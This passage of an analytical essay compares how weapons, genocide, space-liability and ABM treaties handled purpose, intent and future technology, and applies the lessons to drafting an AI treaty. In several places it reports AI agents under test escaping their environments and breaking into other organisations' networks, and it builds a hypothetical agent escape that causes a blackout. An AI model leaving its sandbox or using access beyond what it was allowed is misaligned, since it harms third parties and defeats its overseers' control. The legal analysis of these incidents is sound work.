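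The evidence for the broad reading was much stronger. But the drafting record could not stop a government that no longer liked that reading from rejecting it, and the Protocol's wording gave it an excuse. Article 48 of the 1933 draft had already included the word missing from the Protocol, "lachrymatory" (tear-producing). No treaty in force settled the point until the Chemical Weapons Convention, 68 years after the Protocol, in which states separately promised "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare".

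### How the ban on using biological weapons disappeared and came back

The Biological Weapons Convention has the opposite gap. Article I bans developing and keeping biological weapons but not using them. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have banned use as well as production and possession, the minister who presented it told Parliament (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*). The final text developed from a Soviet redraft of March 1971. On August 5 that year, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, which UNODA counts as the start of the final stage of negotiations. In November, another British minister, Joseph Godber, admitted that the express ban on use had been dropped, although Britain had spent most of its effort trying to keep use covered. He called the result "the best available compromise in the circumstances" (Hansard, 1971).

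At the 1996 review conference, the parties still disagreed about why the Biological Weapons Convention did not explicitly ban use. Some delegations said it did not need to, because the Geneva Protocol already did. One delegation suspected a connection with the reservations to the Protocol, through which some states kept a right to retaliate with biological weapons. It quoted the drafting record as evidence that the convention might not ban use at all.

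Iran proposed adding "use" to the title and Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Opponents feared that amending one article would invite changes to the rest, and that any state that failed to ratify the amendment would appear to condone germ warfare. South Africa suggested declaring that the existing text already banned use. The parties did so in the BWC Fourth Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996), affirming that using biological agents in any way inconsistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I".

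This is a sound reading, since nobody can release a microbe without first acquiring or keeping it. As a joint statement by the parties, it also carries more weight than anything in the 1971 minutes. But drafters of an AI agreement could not rely on the same reasoning, because a person can attack a power grid through a rented online service without possessing the model. A ban on developing and keeping dangerous models would not imply a ban on using them, so the text has to mention use explicitly.

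### The exception for law enforcement

The chemical treaty defines neither "law enforcement" nor the chemicals that a state may use for it, apart from riot control agents. According to the 1994 editorial, an early chairman's text permitted "domestic law enforcement and domestic riot control". Some states, well short of a majority, wanted to protect uses of disabling chemicals beyond customary police practice. Others wanted to keep the word "domestic". One state also needed to protect its use of toxic chemicals in executions. That state was presumably the United States, because its statute, in the version on OpenJurist, lists capital punishment under law enforcement. Negotiators had to finish by August 1992 and had no time to agree on better wording. In the final text, "domestic" applies only to riot control.

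The editorial warned that a state could read this as permission to develop and stockpile almost any disabling chemical if it gave law enforcement as the reason. For that purpose, the treaty bars only the chemicals on its Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled group. States must declare which chemicals they hold for riot control but can keep the names of other law enforcement chemicals secret. The separate promise about riot control agents also singled them out, which let a government argue that the general rules on chemical weapons did not apply to them.

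In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by using a chemical that acts on the central nervous system. The American figure for hostages killed is 129, according to an agency report carried by LatestLY. The parties did not respond with a decision until December 2021. That decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), declares that using such chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The argument is based on the words "types and quantities". When forces spread these chemicals through the air, the dose varies from person to person and the safety margin can be very low, so this type of chemical does not suit the permitted purpose of law enforcement. The decision does not restrict other permitted purposes, such as medicine.

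That March, in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021), Russia had complained that the draft neither listed chemicals nor defined law enforcement, which made accusations easy and uniform enforcement impossible. It also said that an "understanding" needs consensus and must follow from existing rules, and that anything more requires a formal amendment. Iran (2021) likewise saw "major technical ambiguities and legal uncertainties". According to TASS, Russia's envoy said after the vote that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere.

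The last objection is weak, because the decision does not affect farms or hospitals. The co-sponsors also have a good answer to the claim that they invented a rule, since the condition on types and quantities was in the treaty from the start. Russia's objection about consensus is stronger. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the parties adopted the decision by 85 votes to 10. The treaty has 193 parties, so fewer than half voted for it. A court that followed the International Court of Justice's reasoning on the right to strike would probably not treat the decision as an agreement among all the parties.

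Russia's paper also notes that in 2014 the OPCW's scientific advisers found that only 17 of the 59 chemicals governments had declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition. States apply an exception too broadly even when the treaty defines what it covers.

### An AI clause on the same pattern

Suppose the forty states in the imaginary treaty had combined parts of both conventions into this clause:

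> Each party undertakes never to develop, acquire, keep, supply or use an AI model intended for making mass-casualty weapons or carrying out large-scale cyberattacks. This does not apply to safety testing, or to work directly related to protection against such weapons or attacks, as long as the model's abilities and people's access to it are consistent with that purpose.

Some cases are easy to decide under the clause. If an army laboratory trains a model to design a virus for use in war, its government breaches the clause as soon as the work begins, even if the model turns out to be useless. A vaccine institute may train a nearly identical model, and inspectors can compare the institute's stated purpose with its experiments and list of users. Safety testers may teach a small model to give instructions for growing a pathogen, to test whether their safeguards catch it. They lose the exemption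 if they publish the model, because testing does not require public access.

The exception for protection is harder to apply to cyberattacks than to chemical weapons. A gas mask is useless as a weapon, but an AI agent that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help either the hospital or a blackmailer. Inspectors would have to look at the operator's conduct, such as whether it has permission to test the hospital's network and reports the flaws to the hospital. Limiting the exception to protection still helps, because a defence ministry could claim a general exemption for "defence" for nearly all its work.

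The testing exemption also needs a limit. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had escaped from a test, and so had the agent in Belmar. If the Belmar agent was a hacking tool being tested, Arden would claim the exemption, but if it was an ordinary office assistant, the clause would not apply to it. The biological treaty's parties addressed a similar problem in 1996 by declaring that open-air experiments releasing pathogens without a peaceful justification were inconsistent with Article I. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise exempt only tests on systems with no route to other people's networks.

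Governments will probably also ask for an exception for police and intelligence hacking. If the drafters word it as "lawful government activity", they will repeat the law enforcement problem. To avoid that, they would need to specify whose law counts, whether the exception applies abroad, and which tools it allows.

### A model with no single purpose

The clause works worst on the models that cause the most concern. The developer of a general-purpose model intends it for all lawful uses, so the model is not "intended for" making weapons, even if it could help somebody make one. The biological treaty's wording would not cover it either, because a model with millions of ordinary users has a peaceful justification.

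Chemicals also have many uses, but a supply can be divided among them. One tonne of chlorine goes to a waterworks and another to a factory that fills shells, and the treaty applies to each tonne separately. A model is not used up, and the same copy can answer a student and a poisoner within the same minute. "Types" might translate into a model's abilities, but "quantities" has no obvious counterpart, since the number of copies means little when one copy can serve thousands of people.

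One way around this is to apply the test to individual decisions about a model rather than to the whole model. A treaty could require the developer to show what peaceful purpose justified adding a dataset on making pathogens more infectious, removing the safeguards from a version of the model, or opening a particular ability to the public. A developer might justify giving vetted virologists detailed help with dangerous viruses, but would find it much harder to justify giving anonymous users the same help. The test would not cover an ability that emerged from general training without anybody choosing it, unless the developer also had to justify keeping that ability available after finding it.

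### A list, a purpose test, or both

The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its purpose test with an annex that lists certain chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. The prohibition is wider than the annex, and the 2021 decision repeats that it is "not limited to chemicals specifically listed". An AI treaty could use an annexed list in the same way. The list might include models trained on data about enhancing pathogens, agents built to break into industrial control systems, and any model that a specified test shows can help with weapons.

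| Case | Fixed list of banned models | Purpose test | Purpose test with an annexed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army trains a new kind of model, not on any list, to design a virus for war | Not covered | Breach | Breach |
| Vaccine institute trains a model of a listed kind | Breach, despite the peaceful purpose | Allowed | Allowed, if the government declares it and admits inspectors |
| Testers keep a deliberately dangerous model offline | Breach, if it is of a listed kind | Allowed while the test lasts | Allowed, if the government declares a listed model |
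| General-purpose model passes the test of help with weapons | Breach, if the list includes the test | Probably allowed | Probably allowed, but the government must declare it |
| A hostile government gives a false purpose | Purpose does not matter | Hard to disprove | An undeclared model on the list is a breach by itself |

A fixed list is the easiest kind of ban to enforce, but also the easiest to avoid, because a developer can change a model until it no longer fits the description. A purpose test closes that gap, but it only works if outsiders can check what a government tells them. In Hansard's *Geneva Disarmament Committee Draft Treaty*, a minister explained that Britain left inspection of biological sites out of its 1969 draft because it would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse it. The final convention had no inspectors either. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran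 a vast, secret biological weapons programme, partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

The combination is the strongest of the three because failure to declare a listed model is much easier to prove than a hostile purpose. It would also address part of Russia's 2021 complaint, because governments would know in advance which models attract scrutiny. The drafters would have to state in the treaty that listing a model does not make it unlawful and that leaving one off does not make it lawful. Without the second statement, a government with an unlisted weapons model would argue that the parties had considered which models were dangerous and left that one out of the annex.

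## Intent, fault and harm that nobody intended

The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires proof of intent to destroy a group. Proving that a government had this intent is much harder than inspecting a laboratory to see whether its stocks and equipment match its declared purpose. Article II lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. These acts are genocide only if committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

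Governments argued over almost every phrase of that definition for two years and kept good records. Courts have relied on those records ever since, so the convention is an unusually clear example of what happens when a political bargain becomes a legal definition.

### The first draft was a menu

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish jurist, coined the word "genocide" in 1944 and meant more by it than killing. In 1933 he had proposed two crimes, "barbarity" for attacks on members of a group and "vandalism" for destroying the group's art and heritage, as Carstens recounts in *Cultural Genocide’s Surrogates*. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly called for a convention on genocide. The Cuban delegate explained that the Nuremberg tribunal had been unable to punish some acts because the Nazis committed them before the war.

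The UN Secretariat finished a first draft in June 1947, with advice from Lemkin and two other experts, Vespasian Pella and Henri Donnedieu de Vabres. It protected racial, national, linguistic, religious and political groups, and divided genocide into physical, biological and cultural forms. The cultural form included banning a group's language even in private, destroying its books and monuments, exiling the people who represented its culture, and taking away its children.

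The experts disagreed about cultural genocide. Donnedieu de Vabres and Pella thought it stretched the concept of genocide too far and would bring back the old system of minority protection under a new name. Lemkin answered that a group cannot survive without its spirit and moral unity. Schabas reports in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* that Donnedieu de Vabres described the draft as a "maximum programme" from which the General Assembly could select. This makes later deletions better evidence than usual of what governments intended, because the Secretariat had offered them each item and they knew they were choosing.

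### How cultural genocide came out

France was the first to object. In October 1947 it asked for a definition limited to physical and biological genocide, arguing that a cultural category would invite political interference in countries' domestic affairs. In the spring of 1948 an Ad Hoc Committee of seven states (China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela) wrote a second draft. It kept cultural genocide but moved it to a separate article on acts intended to destroy a group's language, religion or culture. The American delegation wanted this article removed. It argued that creating a new international crime was a very grave step and that the crime should cover only barbarous acts against individuals.

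The General Assembly's Sixth (Legal) Committee decided the matter that October. Pakistan's delegate argued that physical genocide was merely the means to cultural genocide. China, the Soviet Union and its allies also wanted to keep the article. Denmark's delegate thought that putting gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same convention showed no sense of proportion. The Swedish delegate wondered whether his country's conversion of the Sami to Christianity would expose it to an accusation. The Brazilian delegate feared that minorities would use the article to resist normal assimilation in new countries, and the New Zealand delegate pointed out that a UN body had called tribal structures in Tanganyika an obstacle to progress. The committee voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions, to leave cultural genocide out.

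The committee restored one item, the forcible transfer of children, on a Greek proposal that passed by 20 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. It rejected a Syrian proposal to also cover measures that force people to abandon their homes.

Delegates gave those reasons in public, but historians add that several opponents were also protecting their own policies. Canada, for example, was then sending Indigenous children to residential schools to assimilate them, and the colonial powers governed peoples whose customs they were trying to change. The Swedish, Brazilian and New Zealand delegates came close to admitting this motive in their speeches, so it has more support than most.

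In *Can a Country Be Guilty of Genocide?*, Sands attributes the Nuremberg judges' silence on genocide largely to American fears that Native and Black Americans might use the term against the United States. The judges gave no such reason. But Schabas quotes minutes from 1945 in which the American negotiator, Robert Jackson, defended a limit on crimes against humanity by referring to "regrettable circumstances at times in our own country" in the treatment of minorities. Jackson was discussing a different crime, so the quotation makes Sands's explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

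### How political groups came out

The Ad Hoc Committee had kept political groups among those protected by four votes to three. The Soviet Union argued that political groups lacked the permanence of a race or nation and did not fit the word "genocide". Lemkin had expressed similar doubts in 1947. Venezuela warned that subversives could use the convention against governments trying to suppress them, and that many states would then refuse to ratify it. France and Haiti supported including political groups. France argued that future genocides would mostly have political grounds, and Haiti argued that governments would disguise any genocide as the suppression of political opponents.

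On October 15, 1948, the Sixth Committee voted 29 to 13 to keep political groups. Six weeks later, Iran, Egypt and Uruguay reopened the question. The United States still favoured including them but conceded so that more states would ratify, and the committee removed them by 22 votes to 6, with 12 abstentions.

Historians such as Norman Naimark attribute the Soviet position to Stalin's record of killing supposed class enemies and political opponents. They are very likely right about Moscow's motive, but it cannot explain the result, because the Soviet Union and its allies had at most six of the 22 votes. The others came from governments with their own reasons, including some that wanted a treaty many states would join. The vote does not show that the delegates thought killing people for their politics was less serious.

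### "Intent to destroy" and "as such"

The Secretariat's draft of the Genocide Convention required the acts to have the "purpose" of destroying a group or preventing its development. The Ad Hoc Committee replaced this with "intent to destroy". In the Sixth Committee, the Soviet Union preferred to describe the acts as "aimed at" physical destruction. The French delegate also favoured a more objective test, and warned that defendants would plead not guilty by denying intent. The Sixth Committee kept "intent" and adopted a Norwegian proposal to add "in whole or in part", so that a prosecutor would not have to prove a plan to kill every member of the group.

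The Ad Hoc Committee had also listed motives, requiring the acts to be "on grounds of" the victims' origin, belief or political opinion. Britain called the list dangerous because an accused person could claim some other motive. New Zealand wanted to keep it, since otherwise somebody might call wartime bombing genocide. Venezuela suggested replacing the list with the words "as such", and the committee agreed by 27 votes to 10, with 6 abstentions. Venezuela's delegate said the words implicitly included motive, but others who voted for the change thought it removed the motive requirement.

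The General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention on December 9, 1948, by 56 votes to none, without settling what the words "as such" required in its definition of genocide. In 2004, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for Rwanda held that attackers must target people because they belong to a particular group, but may also have other motives.

### What judges did with the record until 2015

In 2001, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave its trial judgment on Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the killing of some 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The judges noted that the drafters of the Genocide Convention had considered including cultural genocide but voted against it in 1948. They held that an attack only on a group's culture is not genocide, because criminal law must not punish people for acts that were not crimes at the time. But they treated the destruction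 of mosques and houses as evidence that the attackers intended to destroy the group physically.

The International Court of Justice adopted the same approach in Bosnia v. Serbia in 2007. It cited the Sixth Committee's decision when it held that destroying heritage is not one of the listed acts. It also cited the rejected Syrian proposal to support its view that driving people out of an area is not by itself genocide. It used the removal of political groups from the draft to support a rule that a protected group must be defined by positive characteristics, which excluded "non-Serbs".

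In Croatia v. Serbia (2015), the judges drew a larger conclusion from the drafting record. They reasoned that, because the drafters had dropped cultural genocide, even causing serious mental harm counts as genocide only if the perpetrator intends the physical or biological destruction of the group. This went further than the 1948 vote, in which the delegates removed a separate article with its own list of acts and definition of intent. They did not vote on what "destroy" means in the article that remained. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, an appeal judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal, had made a similar point in 2004, arguing that the text requires a physical or biological act, except for child transfer, but does not say that the intended destruction must also be physical or biological.

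### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in 2017. The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. Myanmar's forces had killed thousands of people, and more than 700,000 had fled to Bangladesh.

The judges turned to the text of the Genocide Convention to interpret "destroy". *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), a summary by the law firm Aceris Law, explains that they did not limit the destruction of a group to its members' deaths, to biological destruction or even to physical injury. The convention's list of genocidal acts includes serious mental harm and the transfer of children, either of which can end a group's existence without killing anybody, but destroying heritage alone is still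 not genocide.

This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2015. It is also surprising because neither government had asked for it. Deen-Racsmány (2026), in *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”*, had observed after the January hearings that both sides accepted the physical and biological reading. Aceris Law describes an argument from context, under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, and the deletion of cultural genocide did not prevent that argument.

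The judges still required "fully conclusive" evidence, and intent to destroy had to be the only reasonable inference from it. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), written before the judgment, argued that these two standards were bound to make findings of genocide rare. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's summary, the judges this time considered all the evidence together, including army-sponsored hate speech, earlier discrimination, sexual violence, attacks on children and the resettlement of Rohingya land. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, but the majority replied that a military aim can coexist with an intent to destroy. This reasoning addresses the defence that Britain had worried about in 1948.

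The six dissenters thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations and had weakened the test by relying on too much context. Cohen and Shany (2026) object in their paper *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the new approach makes genocide hard to tell apart from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and they doubt that this will strengthen the convention. The dissenters' complaint about context has some force, because a long list of background facts can make almost any intent look likely. But the majority kept the closed list of acts, which still separates genocide from expulsion.

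### Has the record locked in a narrow definition?

Carstens describes a dispute in which critics want to revive Lemkin's wider idea of genocide, but treaties and tribunals have repeated a narrow meaning for decades. The critics can fairly complain that bargains made in a few weeks of 1948, partly to gain ratifications, still determine which victims the Genocide Convention protects.

The usual defence of this definition is that the parties agreed to nothing wider. Schabas warns against confusing what lawmakers intended with "the dreams of scholars about the progressive development of the law". Governments have also had chances to widen the definition, but in 1998 they copied it into the Rome Statute without doing so. A state can still adopt a wider definition in its own law. Ethiopia's penal code protected political groups, and in 2006 an Ethiopian court convicted the former dictator Mengistu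 Haile Mariam of genocide under that code.

Carstens takes a third position. She thinks a wider definition of genocide is unnecessary because other law now covers much of the same harm. For example, the International Criminal Court has convicted people over attacks on Timbuktu's heritage, and the convention against racial discrimination provides another legal basis for action. Even if the definition included attacks on libraries and churches, a prosecutor would still have to prove the intent to destroy a group.

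The defence holds for political groups and cultural heritage, because both are missing from the text as well as from what the delegates agreed. It is weaker on the word "destroy", because judges rather than delegates drew the narrow conclusion, and judges were able to abandon it in 2026.

### Why intent does not work for AI accidents

A ban on using AI "with intent to cause mass casualties" would cover a terrorist who used a model to make a weapon, but not the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test entered other organisations' systems. According to the companies, nobody had ordered those intrusions. Nobody ordered the hypothetical blackout in Belmar either.

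Belmar would have a second difficulty, because a private company built the agent. International law attributes a company's conduct to a state only in limited cases, such as when officials direct or control that conduct. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but did not attribute it to Serbia, although Serbia had financed and supplied the army responsible.

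Looking for the agent's own intent doesn't help much either. Its logs might show a plan to enter the grid's control network, but lawyers have no agreed way to decide whether such a plan amounts to intent. New York's RAISE Act partly avoids this problem by covering conduct that would be murder or theft if a person did it. But murder and theft require a state of mind, so a court would still have to imagine what a person behaving like the model would have been thinking.

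Adding some facts to the Belmar case lets us compare the alternatives. The company had already run the test 200 times, and in four of those runs the agent left its test environment without doing damage. An engineer reported this. The managers sent a copy of the report to Arden's regulator, which did nothing, and they started another 200 runs. One of these caused the blackout.

| Standard in the treaty | What Belmar would have to prove | Likely result |
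|---|---|---|
| Intent | Arden's officials, or people under their direction, wanted the blackout | Fails |
| Knowledge | They knew that a blackout would follow in the normal course of events | Fails, though they may have known that an escape would |
| Recklessness | They saw a serious risk and accepted it | Strong against the managers, weaker against the state |
| Duty to prevent | Arden knew or should have known of a serious risk and did not use the means it had | Probably succeeds |
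| Liability without fault | The agent caused the damage | Succeeds, apart from the argument over old switchgear |
| Presumed aim (the MIRI draft) | Somebody trained an AI beyond the limits without authorisation | Fails, because the company trained the agent before the treaty |

### Knowledge and recklessness

Under the Rome Statute, a person knows of a consequence when aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Whether the managers knew that the agent would escape depends on whether Belmar applies this test to a single run or to the whole programme. The chance of an escape in any single run was about one in 50. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape in another 200 was about 98 percent, because 0.98 multiplied by itself 200 times is roughly 0.02. A manager could therefore be nearly certain of an escape without expecting one in any particular run.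 Drafters who choose a knowledge test should specify whether it applies to a single run or a whole programme, and whether the person must foresee the deaths or only the escape.

The 2026 judgment used a looser version for the killing element of genocide. According to Aceris Law, a killing is intentional if the killer either means to cause death or knows that death is a likely consequence. An article listed in Just Security's *Gambia v. Myanmar* had urged the Court to include *dolus eventualis*, the civil-law term for foreseeing a harm as possible and accepting it, which is close to recklessness. Either test would apply only to the killing, and the intent to destroy the group remains a separate requirement.

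A recklessness test suits the managers, who had the engineer's report and carried on. Its main weakness is that it rewards ignorance, since a company that never tested its agent would have no report for Belmar to find. The treaty could fix this by also covering people who should have known of the risk. The recklessness was mostly the company's rather than Arden's, so the treaty would have to oblige Arden to make such conduct a crime and prosecute it, much as the Genocide Convention obliges its parties to punish genocide.

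### A duty to prevent

The Genocide Convention also requires states to prevent genocide, whatever their own intent. Akin reports that in 2026 the judges treated this as a separate duty of due diligence. The duty begins when a state knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk, and its extent depends on how much influence the state has over the people involved. Belmar could show that Arden's regulator had the report and that Arden could have stopped the tests.

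The standard of proof is also lower. According to Aceris Law, the judges required fully conclusive evidence for genocide itself, but for the duties to prevent and punish it they required a high level of certainty suited to the seriousness of the charge. In 2007 Serbia lost on prevention although nobody had proved that it could have stopped the massacre. But it paid no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide. Belmar might likewise win a finding of breach but recover none of its $9 billion.

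Drafters should not copy the duty to prevent genocide unchanged. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches this duty only if genocide takes place. Under that rule, Arden could have ignored the first four escapes without breaching anything. An AI treaty would need a duty that a state can breach before any harm occurs, such as a duty to keep agents under test off other people's networks.

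The Myanmar case offers two more models. The judges found that Myanmar had failed to enact the legislation that the convention requires. A complaining state can prove such a failure with a copy of the statute book. The judges also drew inferences more freely where Myanmar controlled the evidence and would not cooperate, though they left the burden of proof on The Gambia. In an AI case, the logs would be on a company's servers in the accused state. A treaty could require companies to keep these logs and let judges draw conclusions if the logs disappear.

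Due diligence is a flexible standard, and a government may meet it with weak oversight, such as a regulator that only writes letters. It is still the fault standard that best fits an accident at a private company, because it concerns what the government did about a risk it could see, and much of the evidence is in the government's own files.

### Liability without fault

Some treaties impose liability without fault. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage the object causes on the ground. The claimant has to prove only that damage occurred, what caused it and which state launched the object. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability.

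The same treaty has a useful rule for judging Arden's complaint about Belmar's switchgear. A launching state can reduce its liability by proving that the claimant was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. If an AI treaty had that rule, Arden would have to prove gross negligence or intent, and the age of Belmar's equipment alone would probably not be enough.

Governments may be reluctant to accept such a rule for AI. In 1972 few states launched satellites, and governments carried out most launches themselves, whereas an AI treaty would make taxpayers pay for damage caused by private companies. It may also be hard to tell whose agent caused the damage, especially if the developer has published the model. Liability also doesn't prohibit anything, so a rich government could pay for each accident and allow the tests to continue.

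### Presuming the aim

MIRI's drafters faced the problem of intent because a laboratory accused of pursuing superintelligence can always say it only wanted a better chatbot. If the accuser had to show that the pursuit of superintelligence was the only reasonable inference, the laboratory's explanation would usually defeat the charge.

In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, the definitions in *Article II* avoid an inquiry into intent. AI development that violates the draft's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's international agency "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The complaining state would need evidence about computing power and the lack of authorisation, but not about anyone's plans. The definition of "dangerous AI activities" also covers work that substantially increases the risk of superintelligence, regardless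 of intent.

Assuming that any developer who exceeds the training limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence makes the aim easy to prove, but the assumption will sometimes be false. It would cover a hospital group that trained an oversized model to read scans and neglected to apply for permission, and the definition provides no way to rebut it. The assumption is not needed to forbid the training run, because the limits already do that. Its effect is to attribute the gravest purpose in the treaty to a developer that may only have failed to get a licence. Drafters could let the developer rebut the assumption by opening its training records to inspectors. The burden of proof would then fall on the developer, which holds the evidence, and a hospital group that met it would answer only for exceeding the limit without permission.

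## Covering future technology and leaving terms open

The computing limit that the hospital group exceeded is a fixed number, but developers find better ways to train models every year. An AI treaty will therefore start to become outdated soon after the delegates sign it. They can prepare by writing a clause on technology that does not exist yet, by choosing open terms for later readers to interpret, or by agreeing on a procedure for changing the text. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (the ABM Treaty) used all three methods. In 1985, American officials and senators openly disagreed about whether it allowed the United States to test a laser in space.

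### The ABM Treaty's clause on future weapons

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, explains the reasoning behind it: a country able to shoot down incoming missiles might risk starting a nuclear war, so both governments agreed to stay vulnerable. Article III allowed each side two small defended areas, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one. The later dispute was about three other passages:

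- Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- In Article V, each party undertakes "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land.
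- Agreed Statement D is one of seven that the heads of delegation initialled on the day of signature, which appear in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It concerns systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If such systems "are created in the future", specific limits on them "would be subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement under the amendment article.

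"Other physical principles" meant mainly lasers and particle beams. Everybody accepted that neither country could deploy a laser defence without further agreement, but the two sides in Washington disagreed about the stages before deployment. The reading that left the United States broad freedom to test became known as the "broad" reading, and the stricter one as the "narrow" reading.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
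|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research on lasers | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a fixed laser on land | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed |
| Testing a laser in space | Banned by Article V | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Banned until the parties agree on limits |

### The broad reading of 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a presidential directive, describes the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) as an effort to find out whether advanced defensive technologies could help. On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development based on new physical concepts.

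The government had told Congress the opposite for thirteen years. *The Treaty Power*, by Biden and Ritch, points out that the Reagan administration's own annual arms control reports had described the narrow reading. Joseph Biden, then a senator, led part of the opposition to the change, so the article is a participant's account, but anyone could check this claim against the reports.

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the legal case for the broad reading. Article II lists interceptors, launchers and radars, and a laser is none of these, so on this view Articles III to V regulate only the technology of 1972. That would leave Agreed Statement D as the only provision on later technology, and it restricts only deployment. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a study by Republican Senate staff, added that Agreed Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered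 future systems. The word "created" in Agreed Statement D also supported the broad reading. Nobody can create a laser weapon without developing and testing it, so the negotiators seemed to expect development and testing to come before any talks on limits.

Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Article II defines an ABM system by its function. They took the word "currently" to show that the list of parts described the systems of 1972 and did not exclude others. On this reading, Article V bans development and testing in space whatever the technology. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose, because it makes the ban on deploying new technology explicit and sets out the procedure for lifting it. Biden and Ritch also argue that a ban that began only at deployment would come too late to serve the treaty's object, because a country could move from a successful test to a nationwide defence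 quickly and perhaps in secret.

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, was less certain than either camp. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a secret memorandum written the day after the broadcast, he called the legal question ambiguous. The Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems in 1972, but the Soviets had resisted and only reluctantly accepted the limit on deployment. Nitze warned, however, that reading single sentences in isolation could hurt the United States, because its accusation that the Soviets were building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading another agreed statement in light of the whole treaty. He also noted that the narrow reading allowed all the research and tests the government had planned for the next five years, at a cost of $26 billion.

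As a compromise, the administration declared the broad reading justified but kept the programme within the narrow one for the time being. According to a later State Department memorandum, some officials found that even the broad reading did not clearly permit one planned system, so they proposed an interpretation "broader than the broad interpretation".

The Soviet government rejected the reading that its own negotiators had supposedly insisted on. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of its general staff, called the American claim a "deliberate deceit". In later talks, according to an American negotiator cited in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet side held that Agreed Statement D only prohibits and cannot authorise anything.

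### One secret record, two conclusions

Sofaer relied heavily on the negotiating record, which consisted of classified American papers. The Senate asked to see them. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) reports that senators spent many months overcoming the administration's insistence that they accept the new reading without examining the evidence.

Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the papers and announced his findings over three days in March 1987. He concluded that the administration was wrong about the Senate's 1972 debate, what the two governments had done since, and the negotiating record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*. Sofaer conceded that the review of the 1972 debate had been incomplete, and later blamed young lawyers on the staff. But he did not concede on the negotiating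 record, and by September he had finished a three-part study that still defended the broad reading (The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*).

Nunn and Sofaer were closer on the evidence than their conclusions suggest. Nunn acknowledged "some ambiguities" in the record, but found them too small to show that President Nixon had made one agreement with Moscow and presented another to the Senate. Sofaer looked for proof that the Soviet delegates had accepted a ban on testing and did not find it. Whoever has to prove something from an ambiguous record will lose, so each man's conclusion depended heavily on where he placed the burden of proof.

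Under the Vienna Convention's method, Sofaer should bear the burden of proof. The narrow reading fits the word "currently", the general wording of Article V and the treaty's purpose, and both governments had operated under it for years. An ambiguous negotiating record is not enough to overturn it. The strongest point for Sofaer is that Agreed Statement D mentions deployment but omits development and testing, although Article V lists all three.

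The negotiators could have prevented this, and left Sofaer with very little to argue, by asking about lasers in space and recording the answer. They had such an exchange about mobile systems. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether a ban on developing them ruled out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. The Soviet delegation replied in April that there was "a general common understanding" on the matter, and both governments could later cite the exchange.

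### What the secrecy cost

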